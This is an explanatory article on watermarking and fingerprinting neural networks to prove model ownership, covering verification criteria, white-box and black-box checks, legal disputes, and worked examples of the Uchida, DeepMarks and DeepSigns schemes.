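# Watermarking deep neural networks: embedding, verifying and testing marks of ownership

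## What a model watermark is and how it is judged

A model watermark is a secret signal that the owner of a neural network builds into it to show later that another network is a copy. The idea comes from the marks that publishers hide in images, audio and video. In January 2017, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, as far as they knew for the first time. In 2018, Adi, Baum and colleagues showed in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* how an owner could check for a mark by sending inputs to the suspect network and looking at its outputs, without inspecting its weights.

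Owners want such marks because a trained network is expensive to make and cheap to copy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending, estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 cost about $490 million. The estimate rests on rather vague public statements by xAI, so the true figure could be quite different. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

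The money spent on making a model buys a file of numbers. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, estimates that the largest such files take up terabytes. Someone who steals one doesn't need the data or hardware used to make it. Running the stolen model takes computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also takes knowledge of how the network's parts fit together, which a thief may be able to work out from the file.

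One such file leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a strong language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, said within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model. Quantising means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. Mensch did not explain what the watermark was or whether it had helped Mistral recognise the model, so the case is evidence that companies mark their models but not that the marks work.

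Disputes also arise over models that were published openly rather than leaked. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) report in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* that a team released Llama3-V in 2024 without crediting the openly published model it was derived from, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The team withdrew Llama3-V after public scrutiny.

### Why a network has room for a mark

A neural network consists of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. Researchers have tested most watermarks on classification, in which the input might be a photograph and the last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "dog"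 or "lorry". Training adjusts the weights little by little to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones.

Large networks have many more weights than their task strictly needs, and a great many different settings of those weights do the job about equally well. Uchida and colleagues exploited this slack by adding a second term to the loss:

E = E₀ + λE_R

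Here E₀ is the ordinary loss, E_R is large when the weights don't carry the mark, and λ sets how strongly training favours the mark. Adi and colleagues instead trained the network to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, a technique known in computer security as a backdoor. In both cases the owner picks one of the many networks that could do the task, and picks one that nobody else is likely to produce by accident.

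One can measure how much a watermark damages an image by comparing the marked image with the original. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, point out that a network often has no unmarked original, because the mark is embedded during training. Changes to individual weights matter only if they affect the network's performance, so the damage is measured by the loss in performance.

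### Content marks and fingerprints

The phrase "AI watermark" more often refers to a content mark, which is a signal in the text or pictures that a model produces. A content mark helps to determine whether a given model wrote a given passage, whereas a model watermark helps to determine whether one model is a copy of another. The location of the signal doesn't determine which kind it is. Some researchers train a content mark into the weights so that everything the model writes will carry it, but Xu and colleagues still class this as text watermarking because its purpose is to trace text.

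A fingerprint serves the same purpose as a model watermark but embeds nothing. The owner instead uses features that the finished model already has (Boenisch, 2020, *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*). *RandMark* (2026), which presents a watermarking scheme for image models, likewise distinguishes watermarking, which modifies the model's parameters, from fingerprinting, which typically does not.

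Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a fingerprint for language models in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*. They start from a multiple-choice question and record the answer that the owner's model normally gives. They then choose another answer, to which the model assigns a low probability, and search for a string of text that makes the model give that answer when added to the question. The owner keeps the altered questions private as the fingerprint. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it these questions and counts how often it gives the chosen answer.

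Models derived from the original tend to keep these quirks, and independently trained ones mostly lack them. Across four families of language models the method reached an average AUC of 0.986, with perfect separation in three of the four. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model; guessing gives 0.5.)

That is a strong result for fingerprinting, which does not reduce the model's accuracy and works on models already in circulation. An owner cannot add a watermark to a copy that has already leaked, but watermarking lets the owner choose the signal. Two identical copies of a model have identical fingerprints, so a fingerprint cannot reveal which of two customers passed the model on. The owner can trace the copy by putting a different watermark in each customer's model before release.

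"Fingerprinting" once meant only methods that leave the model untouched, but many recent papers on language models also use the word for backdoors that the owner has trained into the model. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" as the general term, calling methods that change nothing "intrinsic" and watermarks "invasive". Anyone reading about a language-model "fingerprint" therefore has to check whether the method altered the model.

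### Three procedures

Adi and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms.

1. **KeyGen** produces the secret key, the information needed to embed the mark and read it back. It may be a matrix of random numbers or a set of images with labels.
2. **Mark** takes a model and the key and returns a marked model.
3. **Verify** takes the key and a suspect model and returns 1 for a match or 0 for none.

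In one version, the key consists of a marking key, which the owner keeps secret, and a verification key, which others may hold. Schemes differ in the algorithms they define. *TATTOOED* (2022), which writes its mark into the weights, has only Mark and Verify, along with sets of possible keys and messages.

Verify usually hides two steps, which Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a study of how marks on image classifiers stand up to attack, set out separately. The verifier first extracts a message m′ from the suspect model and then compares it with the embedded message m. If both are N bits long, the watermark accuracy is

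Δ(m, m′) = (number of positions at which m and m′ agree) / N

and Verify returns 1 when Δ reaches a decision threshold θ. Suppose the owner embedded 256 random bits and 243 of them come back correctly. Then Δ is about 0.95. An unrelated network would agree on about half the bits by luck, so a score near 0.5 is no evidence at all, and θ has to lie well above it.

A 1 from Verify means only that the score passed the threshold. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which concerns graph neural networks, states that a pass alone does not establish legal title, copying, infringement or a breach of licence, and that a failed test does not rule out that the claimant is the owner. A judge would also want to know when the claimant made the key, and whether the claimant tried many keys and reported only the one that matched.

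A zero-bit watermark can only be detected as present or absent, while a multi-bit watermark also carries a message. Li and colleagues explain the terms by counting the possible outputs of a verifier that first decides whether any mark is present and then reads its message. With an N-bit message, there are 2^N + 1 possible outputs: one for each message and one for "no mark". If N is zero, the only two outputs are present and absent.

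Multi-bit marks let an owner give each copy of a model its own number. Uchida and colleagues had this use in mind in 2017, and *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) tested it on 1,000 copies, each with its own random signature. Ten bits are enough to tell 1,000 customers apart if every bit is read correctly, but a real scheme needs more to allow for errors. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Learning Models*, a review of work from 2017 to 2025, Abduljabbar and Younis (2026) report that multi-bit marks are still uncommon where the verifier can only query the model.

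### The criteria and their many names

Uchida and colleagues listed five requirements for a good mark: fidelity, robustness, capacity, security and efficiency. Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019), in *BlackMarks*, added credibility and integrity, and Abduljabbar and Younis list eight requirements. The lists mostly cover the same properties but often use different names for them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Other names |
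|---|---|---|
| Utility | The marked model does its ordinary task about as well as an unmarked one | Fidelity (most authors); functionality-preserving (Adi and colleagues); harmlessness (Xu and colleagues) |
| Stealth | Nobody without the key can tell that the model carries a mark, or where | Secrecy (Boenisch); undetectability (Lukas and colleagues); stealthiness (Xu and colleagues); security (Abduljabbar and Younis) |
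| Forgery resistance | Nobody but the owner can produce a convincing claim to the model | Unforgeability and non-trivial ownership (Adi and colleagues); authentication (Boenisch) |
| Integrity | Independently trained models do not show the mark | Part of reliability (Xu and colleagues) |
| Robustness | The mark survives changes that leave the model useful | Unremovability (Adi and colleagues); persistence; security, where the changes are deliberate attacks (Li and colleagues) |
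| Capacity | The mark can carry a long message | Payload, for the message itself (Li and colleagues) |
| Efficiency | Embedding and checking the mark take little computation | Low overhead |

Several of these terms have more than one meaning in the literature. Boenisch calls a scheme reliable if it seldom misses a stolen copy, while Xu and colleagues call it reliable if it does not match unrelated models. Li and colleagues use "integrity" to cover false alarms and misses in zero-bit marks, but to mean error-free reading of the message in multi-bit ones. *Robust and Lossless Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks via Pooled Membership Inference* (2022) uses "fidelity" both for how well the model still does its task and for how exactly the extracted mark matches the original.

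Many of the lists, including the first, omit forgery resistance. Adi and colleagues complained that earlier constructions did not explicitly deal with fraudulent claims. Integrity covers only innocent coincidence, requiring that the owner's key not detect a mark in a stranger's model. But anyone who can query a model can collect inputs on which it gives strange answers and claim that these were the secret key all along. A scheme with a negligible rate of false alarms can still be open to this kind of forgery unless claimants must commit to their keys beforehand.

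### Why no criterion means anything alone

A useless scheme can perfectly meet almost any one of these criteria. Boenisch gives the example of a verifier that reports a match for every model. It never misses a stolen copy, and no attacker can remove the mark, because the result does not depend on the model. But it also flags every honest developer's model as stolen. Lukas and colleagues likewise note that robustness alone is trivial to achieve for zero-bit marks. Similarly, a verifier that always reports "no match" has perfect integrity, and an owner who embeds nothing gets perfect utility and stealth. A robustness figure therefore means little without the rate at which the same test, at the same threshold, reports a match on models that never had the mark.

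Claims to have removed a mark need the same scrutiny. Setting every weight to zero erases any mark in the weights, but leaves a network that gives the same output for every input. Adi and colleagues therefore count a removal only if the resulting model is about as accurate as the original. An attacker could also discard the stolen model and train an accurate, unmarked one from scratch, which no watermark could prevent. To exclude this case, they limit the attacker's running time, though they note that one could limit access to correctly labelled data instead.

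Lukas and colleagues judge an attack by its effectiveness and efficiency. An attack is effective if the resulting model keeps a high test accuracy but loses the mark, and efficient if it needs few resources compared with retraining. Neither definition can settle how much accuracy a thief would willingly give up, which depends on what the model is for.

### Where the criteria pull against each other

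Li and colleagues draw capacity, utility and robustness as the corners of a triangle, and *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) presents the same three as a "trilemma". The conflict between capacity and robustness is the easiest to see. To make a message survive damage, an owner can spread each bit over many weights or add redundant bits for error correction, but both methods use up capacity. A 1,000-bit message with each bit stored three times takes as much space as a 3,000-bit message stored once.

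Li and colleagues report how many bits the 2017 scheme could store in a small image classifier. In a layer that offered 576 weights for the mark, a 1,024-bit message could be read back without error. At 2,048 bits, 28% of the bits were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A layer with 2,304 weights held 4,096 bits without error.

The classifier's error rate hardly changed. It was 8.04% without a mark and between 7.97% and 8.47% with marks of various lengths in the smaller layer, with no consistent trend as the marks got longer. In this experiment, the layer ran out of room for the message before accuracy visibly suffered. One small network is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that capacity and utility conflict less than the triangle implies, at least while the weights far outnumber the bits an owner needs.

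The decision threshold involves another trade-off. Lowering it catches more copies with damaged marks but also flags more innocent models as copies, and no threshold eliminates both errors. Strengthening the mark eases this problem but can harm the model's performance or make the mark easier to find. Uchida and colleagues found that writing a mark directly into the weights of a finished network degraded its performance, so they embedded theirs during training. Even then, the stronger the second term of the loss, the further the weights may end up from where ordinary training would have left them, and someone searching for a mark can look for that displacement. Backdoors have a similar problem, since each additional secret input with a strange answer is another that someone might find by chance.

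## Choosing between reading the weights and querying the model

An owner has to mark a model before releasing it, without knowing whether a copy will turn up as a file or as an online service. If the owner can get the file, they can look for the mark in the weights or in the activations the weights produce, which is called white-box verification. With an online service, they can only send inputs and study the outputs, which is called black-box verification. Boenisch warns that a mark confined to the weights may be of little use against a thief who offers the model only through a query interface.

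A black-box mark, which is read from the model's answers, can be checked whether the verifier has the model file or only remote access, because anyone who has the file can also run it. But black-box marks usually carry shorter messages than marks in the weights, and every remote test reveals part of the secret key to the suspect.

### Three kinds of access

"White-box" and "black-box" describe what the verifier can see. *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues, 2023) defines the two types of mark this way. Papers also apply the terms to the attacker and to whoever embeds the mark, and the three uses are easy to confuse.

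*PathMark* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) specifies separately what access the owner, the verifier and the attacker have. Its scheme watermarks mixture-of-experts language models, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. The owner needs full access to the weights to train the router to send any text that begins with a secret string through chosen experts. The verifier may have the weights or may only be able to query the model. The attacker has all the weights and can retrain the model, remove experts or store the weights at lower precision, but doesn't know the secret string.

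A black-box mark usually has to withstand a white-box attacker, because a thief who runs a stolen model behind an interface has its weights, while the owner can only query it. Lukas and colleagues note that attacks that modify a model require its weights, while many attacks that train a new model on its answers need only queries. A robustness result for a black-box mark is therefore of little use unless it is clear which of these attackers it assumes.

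*Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only query the model and wants to falsely claim ownership. The owner keeps the mark in a small add-on and attaches it for verification, while the unmarked model handles ordinary requests. This may work well against false claims, but a thief who had the files could leave out the add-on, and the copy would carry no mark.

The embedder's access varies too. In *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) add a sequence of numbers to the weights of a trained network, then retrain it on the original data to preserve its accuracy, so their embedder needs both the weights and that data. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and a central server usually combines their updates. Lansari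 and colleagues describe systems that encrypt these updates so the server can't read them, which would make it hard for the server to train a mark into the weights. The participants hold the model and could embed the mark themselves.

### Where a copy can turn up

A leaked file is the easiest case. White-box verification fits best because the owner can download the file and read the weights without asking anyone or alerting the leaker. However, the leaker can alter the file before posting it. In the Mistral case, the posted file was already at reduced precision (quantized), and VentureBeat quotes a machine-learning researcher who linked to an "unquantized" version within days. An owner should expect several variants and save a copy of each, since the host may take them down. Mistral had also retrained this model from Meta's Llama 2, so a file can carry one company's mark even if the model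 was built from another company's.

When a stolen model is behind a paid interface, the owner can at first use only black-box verification. The thief controls the interface and can close the owner's account, limit queries, alter the answers or replace the model once suspicion arises. Some suspects may also detect and block test queries. Sangeeth and colleagues say that black-box marks tend to be more vulnerable to altered outputs.

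Interfaces also differ in how much they return. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) counts both probabilities and bare labels as black-box access. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires the model's scores for a small set of chosen tokens, and argues that this is realistic because most modern interfaces supply them. But suspects control what their own interfaces return, so an owner worried about stolen models behind interfaces would do better with a mark that can be detected in the answer itself.

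When a customer resells a licensed copy, the owner needs to read that customer's number from the mark. The owner can buy the copy and read the mark from the weights if the reseller sells the model file, but has to query the model if the reseller runs it as a service. *EmbTracker* (2026), a scheme for language models trained by federated learning, assigns each recipient its own trigger inputs so that the owner can identify a copy by querying it. The owner may have to try one recipient's triggers after another, so the number of queries can grow with the number of recipients.

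The reseller has had the weights all along and has had plenty of time to alter them. Several customers can also combine their copies to blur the marks. Li and colleagues describe a scheme, DeepMarks, that uses codes designed to expose such groups. With codes of v bits and a design parameter k, it serves

n = (v² − v) / (k² − k)

customers and can identify groups of up to k − 1 of them. For example, 25-bit codes with k = 4 serve 50 customers and expose groups of up to three. Six bits would be enough to number 50 customers who never cooperated. The owner has one advantage over a customer that is missing against a thief: the licence can require the customer to submit its deployed weights for inspection.

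If a court or auditor can order disclosure, white-box verification is possible even for a model that runs only as a service. Disclosure may also make a mark unnecessary in some cases. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared two models that turn users' photos and videos into animated characters, one from Douyin and one from the company Yiruike. The court found the architectures and the data in the convolutional layers highly identical, and Yiruike submitted no evidence of substantial differences. Douyin won the appeal in March 2025 without a watermark. A mark would matter more if the suspect had changed the weights enough to make a direct comparison inconclusive.

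A suspect can resist an order for disclosure by arguing that it is too broad or would expose trade secrets. Such arguments don't always succeed. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a US judge ordered OpenAI in January 2025 to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a dataset used to train GPT-4. An order for weights would raise a further problem, because the suspect could hand over a different file from the one it runs.

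*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) suggests what a thorough order would contain. It lets the European Commission demand a model's weights and access to the infrastructure hosting it, set a time limit, and require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access. These powers are for evaluations under the EU's AI Act, so an owner can't invoke them in a private dispute, but a judge could set similar terms.

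### What each check costs and gives away

| | Reading the weights | Querying the model |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | Often hundreds or thousands of bits | Often only "present" or "absent"; more if the interface returns scores |
| Cost of a check | Little computation, but getting the file may take a lawsuit | Typically tens of queries |
| What the suspect learns | Nothing, if the owner already has the file | Every test input |
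| What a judge must trust | That this is the file the suspect runs | That the answers come from the suspect's own copy |

Li and colleagues say black-box marks carry short messages because a model's answers contain limited information. A label chosen from ten possibilities conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) suggests a check with about 90 prepared images. Ninety such labels could convey at most 299 bits, and a message of that length would leave no room for error correction.

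Scores carry far more information than labels. Dai and colleagues embedded up to 1,024 bits in language models and could read the message from either the model's activations or its token scores alone. After various attempts to remove the mark, an average of 0.95% of the bits were wrong when read from activations and 1.21% when read from token scores. The error rates were this close because the interface in their test returned token scores. *WGLE* (2025) also presents a multi-bit black-box mark, for graph neural networks. Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a long message. In the example from Gao and colleagues, the choice of experts encodes only about 29 bits.

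The remote check takes about 50 queries. Marked models gave the expected reply more than 99% of the time, and unmarked ones less than 1%. However, the verifier sends the same secret string every time. If a service always gives the same answer to the same input, 50 queries provide no more evidence than one. Different test inputs would provide stronger evidence.

Each query also reveals a trigger input, which the suspect can record. *Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* points out that someone who obtains the trigger inputs can reuse them to support a false claim. A suspect could also retrain the model to stop responding to them. An owner with a fixed trigger set should therefore hold some inputs back for a later hearing. The method in that paper instead generates new triggers from a secret key for each check.

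An owner who reads the weights from a downloaded file in private reveals nothing, but doing so in court may expose the key to the other side's experts. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a trusted authority that receives the owner's signature, checks that it is valid, looks for the corresponding mark in the model and keeps everything confidential. The owner then depends on the authority to protect the secret.

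A judge who relies on a remote check also has to rule out that the service is forwarding its users' queries to the owner's paid interface. Such a service would pass the check without having copied any weights. If the model file is disclosed, the judge can run the same inputs through that model and the public service and see whether the answers agree.

Neither reading the weights nor querying the model shows when the owner made the key. In the protocol from *Agentic Copyright Watermarking against Adversarial Evidence Forgery with Purification-Agnostic Curriculum Proxy Learning* (2024), the owner applies to the verifier before any dispute begins for a function that produces evidence in a standard form, and then embeds that evidence in the model. If a dispute follows, the verifier asks both sides for their evidence and decides between them.

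### From a remote check to a demand for the weights

An owner can use both checks in sequence. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attack* (2021) describes an owner first querying suspicious services to gather evidence and then, usually with the help of law enforcement, extracting a second mark from the suspect's weights.

The remote check matters because a plaintiff usually has to present some evidence before a court will order disclosure. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by a US law firm, explains that the plaintiff must support an inference of copying that is plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss. It cites a 2015 ruling that let a software company's claims proceed because the rival's product had the same quirks and bugs. A trigger response is a quirk planted by the owner, so it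 could plausibly serve as the same kind of evidence. This is an argument by analogy, though, because none of the cases the firm discusses involved a watermark.

It would also help only with copied weights. In February 2026 a US judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret claims against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used the secrets. The judge allowed xAI to amend the claims. They concerned source code and other confidential material that former employees had taken, and a mark in xAI's models could not have shown what happened to those files.

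Some schemes support both checks, so the owner need not guess in advance whether a copy's weights will be accessible. An owner can embed two separate marks, one in the weights and one in the answers. If the suspect trains away the unusual answers, the mark in the weights may survive, but the owner may no longer have the evidence needed to get a court to order disclosure of the weights. Alternatively, Dai and colleagues embed a single mark that can be read both ways. They slightly shift the model's internal representation of facts it has already learned, which also shifts its token scores. This avoids conspicuous answers that a suspect might notice, but damage to the mark can spoil both readings.

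Gao and colleagues' method falls in between. They first train the router to choose the secret path and then teach the model to give a fixed reply to the secret string. The mark in the routing doesn't depend on that reply, so the owner can still look for the mark in the weights if the model no longer gives the reply.

### Reading the mark from ordinary outputs

In a third setting, called box-free or sometimes "no-box", the verifier needs neither the weights nor special queries. It suits generative models because an image, unlike a single label, has room for a hidden signal. One network hides a mark in every image the model produces, and a second network recovers it. The owner can then test pictures found online, even without access to the service that made them. Content marks use the same technique, but here the owner uses it to recognise copies of the model.

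The kinds of theft that a mark hidden in a model's images protects against depend on where the mark is added. In some designs, a separate network adds it after the model has made each image, so someone who stole only the image model's weights would get unmarked images. The mark can still expose a thief who trains a new model on the published images, because the new model tends to reproduce it. Other designs train the image model itself to produce marked images.

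Box-free marks have not held up well against deliberate removal. *Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on image-processing models under three assumptions about the attacker's access. The attacks removed the marks in all three cases while preserving image quality, even when the attacker had no access to the watermark reader.

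*Decoder Gradient Shields* (2026), by much of the same team, proposes a defence against attackers who send images to the reader and use its responses to learn how to erase the mark. The defence distorts the information these attackers learn from, and it stopped the attack in every setting tested, both for removing rain from photographs and for generating images. This makes it safer to let the public check images for a mark, but it doesn't address the 2024 attack that worked without the reader.

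## Embedding a mark in the weights or activations

An owner who expects to obtain a suspect model's file can hide a long message in the network's weights or activations. In 2017, Uchida and colleagues showed how to do this with weights, and many later schemes keep most of their method. The owner reduces one layer's weights to a list of numbers, then trains the network until those numbers, combined according to a secret key, produce the message.

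### How the 2017 scheme works

The scheme marks a convolutional layer, the main kind of layer in many image classifiers. The layer contains many filters, which are small blocks of weights that the network slides across an image to detect patterns such as edges.

1. The owner averages the layer's filters position by position and lists the averages as w, a vector of M numbers. Anyone can shuffle the filters without changing the network's answers, as long as they rearrange the next layer to match. Averaging makes the mark independent of the order.
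2. The owner draws a secret matrix X with one row for each message bit and one column for each number in w. Every entry is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. The owner trains the network with an extra term in the loss. For each row of X, this term pushes the weighted sum Σ_i X_ji w_i, known as a projection, above zero if bit j is 1 and below zero if it is 0.
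4. To read the message later, the owner computes the same projections from the suspect model's weights. A projection of zero or more gives a 1, and a negative one gives a 0.

In the combined loss E₀ + λE_R, the second term is

E_R(w) = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

y_j = σ(Σ_i X_ji w_i), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here b_j is the j-th bit of the message. The function σ maps each projection into the range from 0 to 1, so y_j is close to 1 for a large positive projection and close to 0 for a large negative one. If b_j is 1, that bit's term reduces to −log y_j, which shrinks towards zero as y_j approaches 1. If b_j is 0, the term shrinks towards zero as y_j approaches 0. This measure of mismatch is called cross-entropy, and classifiers commonly use it for their ordinary task too. Training changes the network's weights but not X.

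### A worked example

Suppose a layer has four averaged weights and the owner wants to embed the message 1, 0. To keep the arithmetic easy, every entry of X is 1 or −1.

w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1)

first row of X = (1, −1, 1, 1)

second row of X = (1, 1, 1, −1)

The first projection is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, which correctly reads as 1. The second is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3, which also reads as 1 but should be 0.

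To correct it, training needs the slope of E_R with respect to each weight, which works out as

∂E_R/∂w_i = Σ_j (y_j − b_j) X_ji

In this case y₁ = 0.668 and y₂ = 0.574, so the errors y_j − b_j are −0.332 and 0.574. The wrong bit has the larger error and gets the stronger push. Adding up the two rows, each multiplied by its error, gives slopes of (0.243, 0.906, 0.243, −0.906). Training moves each weight against its slope. With a step size of 0.2, the new weights are

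w = (0.151, −0.281, 0.251, 0.281)

The projections are now about 0.97 and −0.16, so the message reads 1, 0 as intended, and E_R has fallen from 1.26 to 0.94. The second projection is still close to zero, so a small change to the weights could flip the second bit back. Further updates would widen the margin, because E_R keeps falling as the projections move away from zero.

In a real network, the ordinary loss also changes the same weights, and the steps are much smaller. Uchida and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and set λ to 0.01, so the mark's loss initially contributed 0.001 times its slope to each step. They trained the network for roughly 156,000 updates.

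Reversing the signs in the second row of X would also have corrected the bit without changing the network, so the owner has to commit to X beforehand.

### What the original experiments found

Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a wide residual network, a type of image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The marked layer had 64 filters of 576 weights each, and averaging across the filters reduced the layer's 36,864 weights to 576 values.

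They compared the random matrix with two simpler ones. Each bit depends on a single averaged weight in the "direct" matrix and on the difference between two averaged weights in the "difference" matrix.

| Matrix | Test error | E_R after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmarked network) | 8.04% | – |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Difference | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.0005 |

All three marks read back with no bit errors. The differences in test error are too small to rank the matrices, since the largest gap from the unmarked network is 33 of the 10,000 test images. The values of E_R differ far more. With the random matrix, every bit depends on all 576 averages, so small shifts in them add up to a large projection.

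The simpler matrices also visibly changed the distribution of weights. The direct matrix drove many weights close to 2, and the difference matrix pushed most weights away from zero in both directions. With the random matrix, the distribution looked much like that of an unmarked network, although later researchers found a statistical trace there too.

The message in these experiments was 256 ones. For the random matrix this makes no difference, because a row is as likely as its negative, so ones are no easier to embed than zeros. It probably exaggerated the trace left by the direct matrix, because every chosen average had to be positive, whereas a mixed message would have pushed some of them negative.

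### How many bits fit

The network's spare weights leave some room for the mark, and so does the message, because each bit requires only that a projection fall on the correct side of zero. Changing each of 64 filters slightly can also shift their average.

If the message has no more bits than w has numbers, some w will produce it. The rows of a random X are almost certain to be linearly independent, so the owner could even choose the exact value of every projection. Experiments are needed to show whether the network still classifies well with that w.

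This scheme should be able to embed up to about two bits per averaged weight. Embedding a message is the same mathematical problem as training a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, with the rows of X as its inputs and the message bits as their labels. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a perceptron with M weights can usually fit random labels for up to about 2M inputs, and almost never for many more. Uchida and colleagues advised keeping the message shorter than w because a longer one creates more conditions than unknowns, but each condition constrains only a sign, which is easier to satisfy than an exact value.

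The measured error rates are consistent with that. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the original paper, reports them for messages of up to 2,048 bits, and Li and colleagues give results for 4,096 bits.

| Numbers in w | Predicted limit (2M) | Longest message read without error | Next length tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,152 bits | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits: 28% wrong |
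| 1,152 | 2,304 bits | 2,048 bits | 4,096 bits: 26% wrong |
| 2,304 | 4,608 bits | 4,096 bits | none |

Each test doubled the message length, so these results don't locate the limit precisely. The original advice is still sensible, because messages near the limit have thin margins. In the smallest layer, E_R rose from 0.0008 at 512 bits to 0.067 at 1,024, even though every bit was still correct.

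A different way of reading the projections makes room for slightly more. Li and colleagues describe a variant called spread-transform dither modulation, which divides the number line into narrow alternating stripes for 0 and 1. It replaces y_j with

y_j = σ(α sin(β Σ_i X_ji w_i))

with α and β both set to 10. A projection then never has to move far to reach a stripe with the right value. The layer with 576 averages held 1,200 bits without error, and at 2,048 bits only 5% were wrong, compared with 28% for the original scheme. The obvious risk is that a small disturbance could also push a projection into the neighbouring stripe. In the tests that Li and colleagues report, however, further training on the same data caused no bit errors.

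### Marking each customer's copy

*DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) uses the 2017 scheme to embed the codes from the previous section that expose groups of colluding customers. The owner briefly trains a separate copy of the finished network for each customer. Each copy's projections, Xw, have to match a list of numbers f built from that customer's code, so the extra term is the mean squared difference between f and Xw.

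This arrangement relies on projections being linear. If two customers average their weights, they also average the projections. Bits that are 1 in both codes still score near 1, while bits that differ score near 0. The owner recovers the shared 1s by counting only high scores as 1.

In one example with seven customers, customer 6 has the code 1100110 and customer 7 has 1110001. Averaging their models gives 1100000, which no other pair would produce. The guarantee for this code covers at most two colluders, and customers 4, 6 and 7 together would also give 1100000.

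In tests with 31-bit codes for 31 customers, the method identified every member of groups of up to five and flagged nobody else. It missed some members of larger groups, and the share it identified eventually fell to about 19%. Marking did not reduce accuracy, as the marked CIFAR-10 classifier scored 92.03%, compared with 91.99% after the same extra training without a mark. Embedding a code took only five passes over the training data, which matters when every customer needs a separate copy.

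### Moving the mark into the activations

*DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) hides the message in the average activations that secret inputs produce at a chosen layer, so the mark depends on data as well as weights. Reading it still requires white-box access.

For each image, a layer with 512 units produces 512 activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with 512 dimensions. Images of the same class tend to form a cloud of such points. DeepSigns models each cloud as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and stores the message in the centres of one or more secretly chosen clouds. The total loss is E₀ + λ₁loss₁ + λ₂loss₂, with

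loss₁ = ‖μ_y − f(x)‖² − Σ_(i≠y) ‖μ_i − f(x)‖²

loss₂ = −Σ_k Σ_j [b_kj ln G_kj + (1 − b_kj) ln(1 − G_kj)], where G = σ(μA)

In these formulas, f(x) is the list of activations for image x, y is the image's correct class, and μ_i is the centre of class i. Loss₁ pulls each image's activations towards the centre of its own class and away from the others. Loss₂ is the cross-entropy from the 2017 scheme, with the chosen centres μ in place of the averaged weights and a secret random matrix A in place of X. Loss₁ is necessary because training adjusts the centres as well as the weights. Without it, training could satisfy loss₂ by moving only the centres, and the network's activations would carry no message.

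To read the mark, the owner runs secret images from the chosen classes through the suspect model. Rouhani and colleagues used 1% of the training data for this. The owner records the activations at the marked layer, averages them for each class, multiplies the averages by A and thresholds the results. The images are part of the key, so someone who has only the weights and A doesn't have the whole key.

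Because activations are computed from data passing through the network, a change to any earlier layer can shift them, whereas a mark in the weights changes only if someone alters the layer that holds it. Reading the mark also relies on the network's structure. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) points out that adding dummy neurons lengthens the list of activations, so it no longer fits the matrix used to read the mark.

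Rouhani and colleagues argued that marking activations would allow more flexibility than marking weights, and that using weights limits capacity, but their results don't show an advantage in capacity. They reported that their scheme, DeepSigns, could fit 64 bits in a classifier of handwritten digits and 128 bits in each of two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Longer messages lowered accuracy and caused more bit errors. The 2017 scheme held at least 1,024 bits in every layer tested. The comparison is loose because the schemes were tested on different layers. DeepSigns used the second-to-last layer, which probably has less room for a mark because its activations have to keep the classes apart for the final layer.

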